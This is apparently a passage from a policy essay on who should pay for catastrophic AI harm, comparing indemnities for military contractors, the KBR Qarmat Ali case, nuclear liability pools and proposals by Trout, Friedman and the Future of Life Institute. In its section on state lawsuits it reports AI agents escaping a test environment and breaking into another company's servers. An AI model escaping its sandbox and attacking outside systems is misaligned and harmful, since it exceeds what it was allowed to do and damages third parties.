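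Defining the harms that an indemnity covers would be difficult. A narrow definition might include only the damage a model does to other computers after escaping from a test. A broad one might include any harm from the model, including harm to the lab's commercial customers, and the government would then be insuring a private business.

### KBR at Qarmat Ali

The Army gave an unusually broad indemnity to KBR, an American engineering company, just before the invasion of Iraq. According to administrative judge Delman in *Kellogg Brown & Root Services, Inc*, the Army wanted KBR to repair Iraq's oil industry, and the company asked for protection on March 3, 2003. Five days later it received a cost-reimbursement contract worth up to $7 billion. The secretary of the Army approved the indemnity on March 19, after officials warned that KBR would have to make repairs without enough time to study the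 conditions. The hazards listed in the contract included explosions, chemical weapons, and any sudden or gradual release of toxic substances.

One of the sites was the Qarmat Ali water treatment plant near Basra, where the soil contained sodium dichromate, an anti-corrosion powder that can cause cancer. American and British soldiers who had guarded KBR's staff or the plant began suing the company for negligence in late 2008. An Oregon jury awarded one group $85.2 million in 2012, which the judge reduced to $81 million. The trial court found that KBR had concealed the danger. In 2015 an appeals court threw out the judgment because the Oregon court had no jurisdiction over what KBR did in Iraq.

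KBR asked the Army to pay more than $30 million in legal costs. The Army refused, arguing that it had never meant to cover the results of KBR's own misconduct. The board that hears military contract disputes ruled for KBR in August 2015. Delman wrote that the exclusion for misconduct did not apply to outsiders' claims, even if KBR had behaved badly. In *Army Ordered to Pay KBR's Legal Expenses*, the watchdog group POGO concluded that the government was also responsible for any judgments and settlements.

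The case does not show that the indemnity made KBR careless, because no similar contractor worked at the plant without an indemnity and the soldiers' injuries were in dispute. The law firm Susman Godfrey's *KBR Wins in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit* reports that the company later won another appeal, and cites British tests in 2003 that found contamination well below official guidance levels.

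There is better evidence that the indemnity weakened control over legal costs. POGO's *KBR May Be Abusing Indemnification Provision in Iraq Contract* describes lawyers charging up to $750 an hour. Senator Ron Wyden complained of more than $500,000 in expert witness fees, which covered hours that one witness spent asleep at a deposition. The clause let the Army direct KBR's defense, but the Army chose to stay neutral. The Army could also refuse any payment that was not "just and reasonable". In another case, it had used that power to pay only $646,000 of the $1.5 million that a vaccine maker claimed.

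The government classified KBR's indemnity clause for years. The secretary of the Army later told Congress that no other Army contract for services in such operations since 2001 had one, according to Mother Jones' *Does KBR Have a Secret Get-out-of-Court-Free Card?* (2010). Congress then required the Pentagon to report and justify indemnities connected with military operations abroad, according to the Oregon members' announcement, *Schrader, Blumenauer, Wyden, Merkley Secure Provision in NDAA to Bring Transparency*. That rule might not cover an AI project at a data center in the United States.

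### What AI companies face without an indemnity

AI companies answer for harm mainly under ordinary state law. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. He wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices he challenges.

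Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. The company also said it has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT. The state's claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and it seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Attorney General's Office also wants the court to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable.

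An indemnity under Public Law 85-804 would probably not have protected OpenAI from most of this. The clause covers injuries and property damage. That could include a claim by Hugging Face for harm to its servers, if the tests had been part of a defense contract that listed the risk. The clause does not mention court-ordered changes, surrendered profits or civil penalties, and it protects "the Contractor" but does not mention the contractor's executives. State prosecutors could therefore still pressure an indemnified lab.

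Private insurance would cover only a small part of a disaster. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. More than 60 ordinary insurers asked in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and state officials have approved over 80% of such requests.

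### Who would pay under the proposals

Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, has adapted the reactor scheme in the most detail. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the developer alone should pay for an AI catastrophe, up to a cap, whether or not it was at fault. The law would require every frontier developer to carry insurance. The cap would be well above what a developer could pay from its own assets, though Trout doubts that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would make anyone more careful.

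Trout presents this as the nuclear precedent, but it is closer to the international treaties behind Britain's rules than to the Price-Anderson Act. The Department of Energy explains that the Act leaves each state's injury law in place.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) also proposes a federal indemnity, which developers must pay for, to cover harm too large to insure. The fee for each training run would depend on its risk. For example, if experts put the chance of a $20 billion disaster at one in a thousand, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $20 million. The government would spend the fees on safety research, matching what developers contributed to projects of their choice. Trout argues that the government would have to help after a disaster anyway, so it may as well charge for the protection beforehand.

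Other proposals copy the layered structure of the Price-Anderson scheme for nuclear reactors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) would have private insurers pay first, then the industry, then the government. It slightly overstates the precedent, because the government has not promised reactor owners a third layer. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also follows Price-Anderson but focuses on everyday products, such as self-driving cars and tools that predict medical risks. CSIS recommends that Congress design a federal layer now for disasters that strike many policyholders at once, and introduce it in stages.

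Friedman proposes that the other frontier labs, rather than the government, cover whatever a lab could not pay after a catastrophe, each in proportion to how risky it was. Normally they would pay only after the responsible lab had used up its own money, so that it could not take risks with theirs. Friedman allows for exceptions, such as when the public would not want to bankrupt a lab on the verge of a safety breakthrough.

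The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, goes furthest toward making developers pay. Under its model state law, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, every developer that contributed to an AI model would be liable for all the harm from a catastrophe, regardless of fault and without a cap. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill would also cancel contracts that require others to indemnify the developer. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that developers use such contracts to push liability onto smaller companies.

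That ban would probably not stop a federal indemnity, because federal law prevails over conflicting state law. A lab could then be held strictly liable in a state court while the Treasury paid the damages, as happened with the companies that ran Hanford.

| Scheme | Who is liable | Cap | Required insurance | Government money | Effect of misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons contractors | Whoever state law holds liable | Above $16 billion | None in practice | Pays everything up to the cap | Cover continues |
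| Commercial reactors | Whoever state law holds liable | About $16.3 billion | $500 million per reactor, then a shared pool | Congress decides above the cap | The owner may owe punitive damages |
| Public Law 85-804 | Whoever ordinary law holds liable | None | If the agency head asks for it | Pays what insurance does not | Cover continues for outsiders' claims |
| Trout | The developer alone | Well above the developer's assets | Yes | A separate indemnity, for a fee | Victims need not prove fault |
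| Friedman | The responsible lab, then its rivals | None | No, but labs could insure one another | None | The responsible lab could lose federal grants, whatever its fault |
| Future of Life Institute | Every developer of the model | None | No | None | Same liability regardless of fault |

These writers usually compare AI with nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), for example, calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI, while conceding that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. None of them proposes the weapons-contractor scheme, in which the government fully indemnifies the contractor and the contractor pays nothing for it. But if the government hired the labs to build AI for national security, the labs could ask for the terms that DuPont received, and Public Law 85-804 would let an agency grant similar terms without a new act of Congress.

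### A $20 billion accident

Suppose there are five frontier labs, each able to pay $10 billion before going bankrupt. One of them, working alone under a government contract, builds a model that does $20 billion of damage to outsiders.

The reactor scheme needs adjustment to fit so few companies. At the present maximum of $165.9 million per reactor, five labs with one share each would raise only about $830 million. To match the reactor pool, each lab would have to promise about $3.2 billion. The table's figures, in billions of dollars, are based on the assumptions that each lab makes this promise, that both nuclear schemes have a cap of $16.3 billion, and that the agency did not require insurance under Public Law 85-804.

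| Scheme | Insurers | Responsible lab | Other four labs | Government, as promised | Unpaid unless Congress acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor scheme | 0.5 | 3.2 | 12.6 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Weapons-contractor scheme | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.3 | 3.7 |
| Public Law 85-804 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Shared liability among labs | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Model state law, no indemnity | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose a precaution removes a 1% yearly chance of this accident. It is worth $200 million a year to the public. Under the weapons-contractor scheme, it is worth nothing to the lab, apart from its reputation and future business. Under the reactor scheme, it is worth about $32 million to the lab and the same to each of its four rivals. Shared liability raises the lab's stake to $100 million and gives each rival a stake of $25 million. The model law also gives the lab a $100 million stake, but victims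 could lose half of what they are owed.

Pooling is attractive mainly because a lab that might have to pay for a competitor's accident has a reason to ask how that competitor tests its models. Friedman expects labs to share safety tools and agree on audits, and suggests an antitrust exemption to allow this. However, labs would have to show competitors work they normally keep secret, which they might not be able to do on a classified project.

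Friedman would divide the cost among labs by estimating each lab's risk from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue. A lab could reduce its share by shrinking, but better tests would not reduce it unless the formula counted them. Trout identified the same weakness in the reactor scheme, under which owners once paid the government a fee based on each plant's maximum power and got no reward for running it carefully.

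### Whether insurers would police safety

A private insurer has a reason to prevent accidents, because it pays for them. Shavell's models suggest that compulsory insurance improves care only if the insurer can see how careful its customer is. AI insurers have little past data and limited access to the labs, so they would need to get this information another way, which may not be possible.

Trout thinks insurers could assess and reduce the risks of AI, even though there have been few AI disasters to study. Nuclear insurers have the same problem, so they model how an accident might unfold and send engineers to inspect the plants. Insurers often avoid paying for safety research because competitors benefit from it, and avoid imposing strict rules because customers can leave. Trout argues that neither problem would arise if the risk were so large that insurers had to pool their money and the law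 required labs to buy the cover. The insurers could also press the government for tougher regulation, since it would reduce their losses.

Trout's best example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry runs to inspect its own plants. The utilities' mutual insurer, which its customers own, requires its members to belong to INPO. INPO once shared warnings that had gone unheeded with a utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. This is good evidence that companies can discipline one another. But the industry founded INPO in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident and 22 years after Price-Anderson became law. Shared insurance alone had not produced anything like it before then. INPO has also always worked alongside a regulator that can close reactors.

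Cyber insurance has a less encouraging record. CSIS says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify that customers had the protections they claimed. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites research by the legal scholar Shauhin Talesh suggesting that these insurers acted as regulators by turning disputed risks into standards for coverage. Both can be true, because an insurer can require a security measure without checking whether it works.

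CSIS also reports that generative AI fails three standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. Nobody knows the maximum possible loss or how often losses will occur, and insurers cannot see which AI models their customers use or how they control them. CSIS proposes that a federal agency collect reports of AI incidents, as aviation authorities do, and that governments license independent organizations to check AI systems against published standards. An incident database would help insurers assess common failures, but it would help much less with a catastrophe that has never happened, for which they would still depend on risk models and inspections.

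A later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), puts more weight on the conditions under which insurance improves safety. Critics have found insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI safer, but is unlikely to without a carefully designed mandate. In Trout's view, the mandate should cover only catastrophes, encourage a single specialist insurer or a mutual, and stop a lab from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout's employer could profit from a mandate but did not pay for the research.

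Trout's plan prices the federal indemnity by surveying experts, including the labs, so it does not need loss data. Respondents give their own estimates and predict what others will answer, and they earn more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. If the group predicts that 20% of its members will put the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand, and 30% do, everyone who gave that answer earns a reward. People tend to expect their sincere opinions to be more common than others expect, so honest answers earn more on average if most other respondents are honest.

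Labs would want to understate the risk to lower their fees, so Trout would ignore a lab's own estimates when calculating its fee. The harder problem is that nobody can compare the estimates with a record of real disasters. If most experts overlook the same danger, the survey rewards them for agreeing. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

### Could an indemnity depend on inspection?

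Public Law 85-804 already places a weak safety condition on indemnity. Before the agency approves the indemnity, officials must state that the contractor is complying with the government's safety requirements, but the standard clause does not require them to check again. The statement also means very little if the government has no safety rules for training AI models.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that a government promising to cover disasters can ask for something in return, such as security measures, disclosure or a premium. An agency could likewise write inspections into the contract, but deciding what to do when a lab fails one would be difficult.

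Canceling the indemnity after an accident would hurt the victims as well as the lab. In the $20 billion example, if the lab could pay only $10 billion, the victims would receive half of what they were owed. The government could instead pay the victims in full and then charge the lab a fixed share, perhaps $1 billion, if the lab had hidden a hazard or refused an inspection. The present clause would have to be reworded, because it protects a contractor even against claims the government takes over from victims.

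It would be better to inspect before the danger arises. The indemnity could cover one training run at a time and begin only after inspectors had seen the test results and the security arrangements. They could make this check when Trout's fee for each run came due. A lab that refused access would have to go ahead without indemnity, and if the government owned the data center, it could keep the run from starting.

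The government might not want to stop a risky AI project. With a war about to begin, the Army approved KBR's indemnity in 16 days, and an agency that feared a foreign rival could hurry an AI inspection too. A private insurer would have less reason to hurry. If it had to pay the first $500 million of losses from any accident, removing a 1% yearly risk of an accident that large would save it an average of $5 million a year. That would pay for a team of engineers, although the precaution would be worth 40 times as much to the public. Under Public Law 85-804, the agency head can decide not to require insurance, so an insurer's refusal to cover a project could block it only if Congress made private coverage compulsory.
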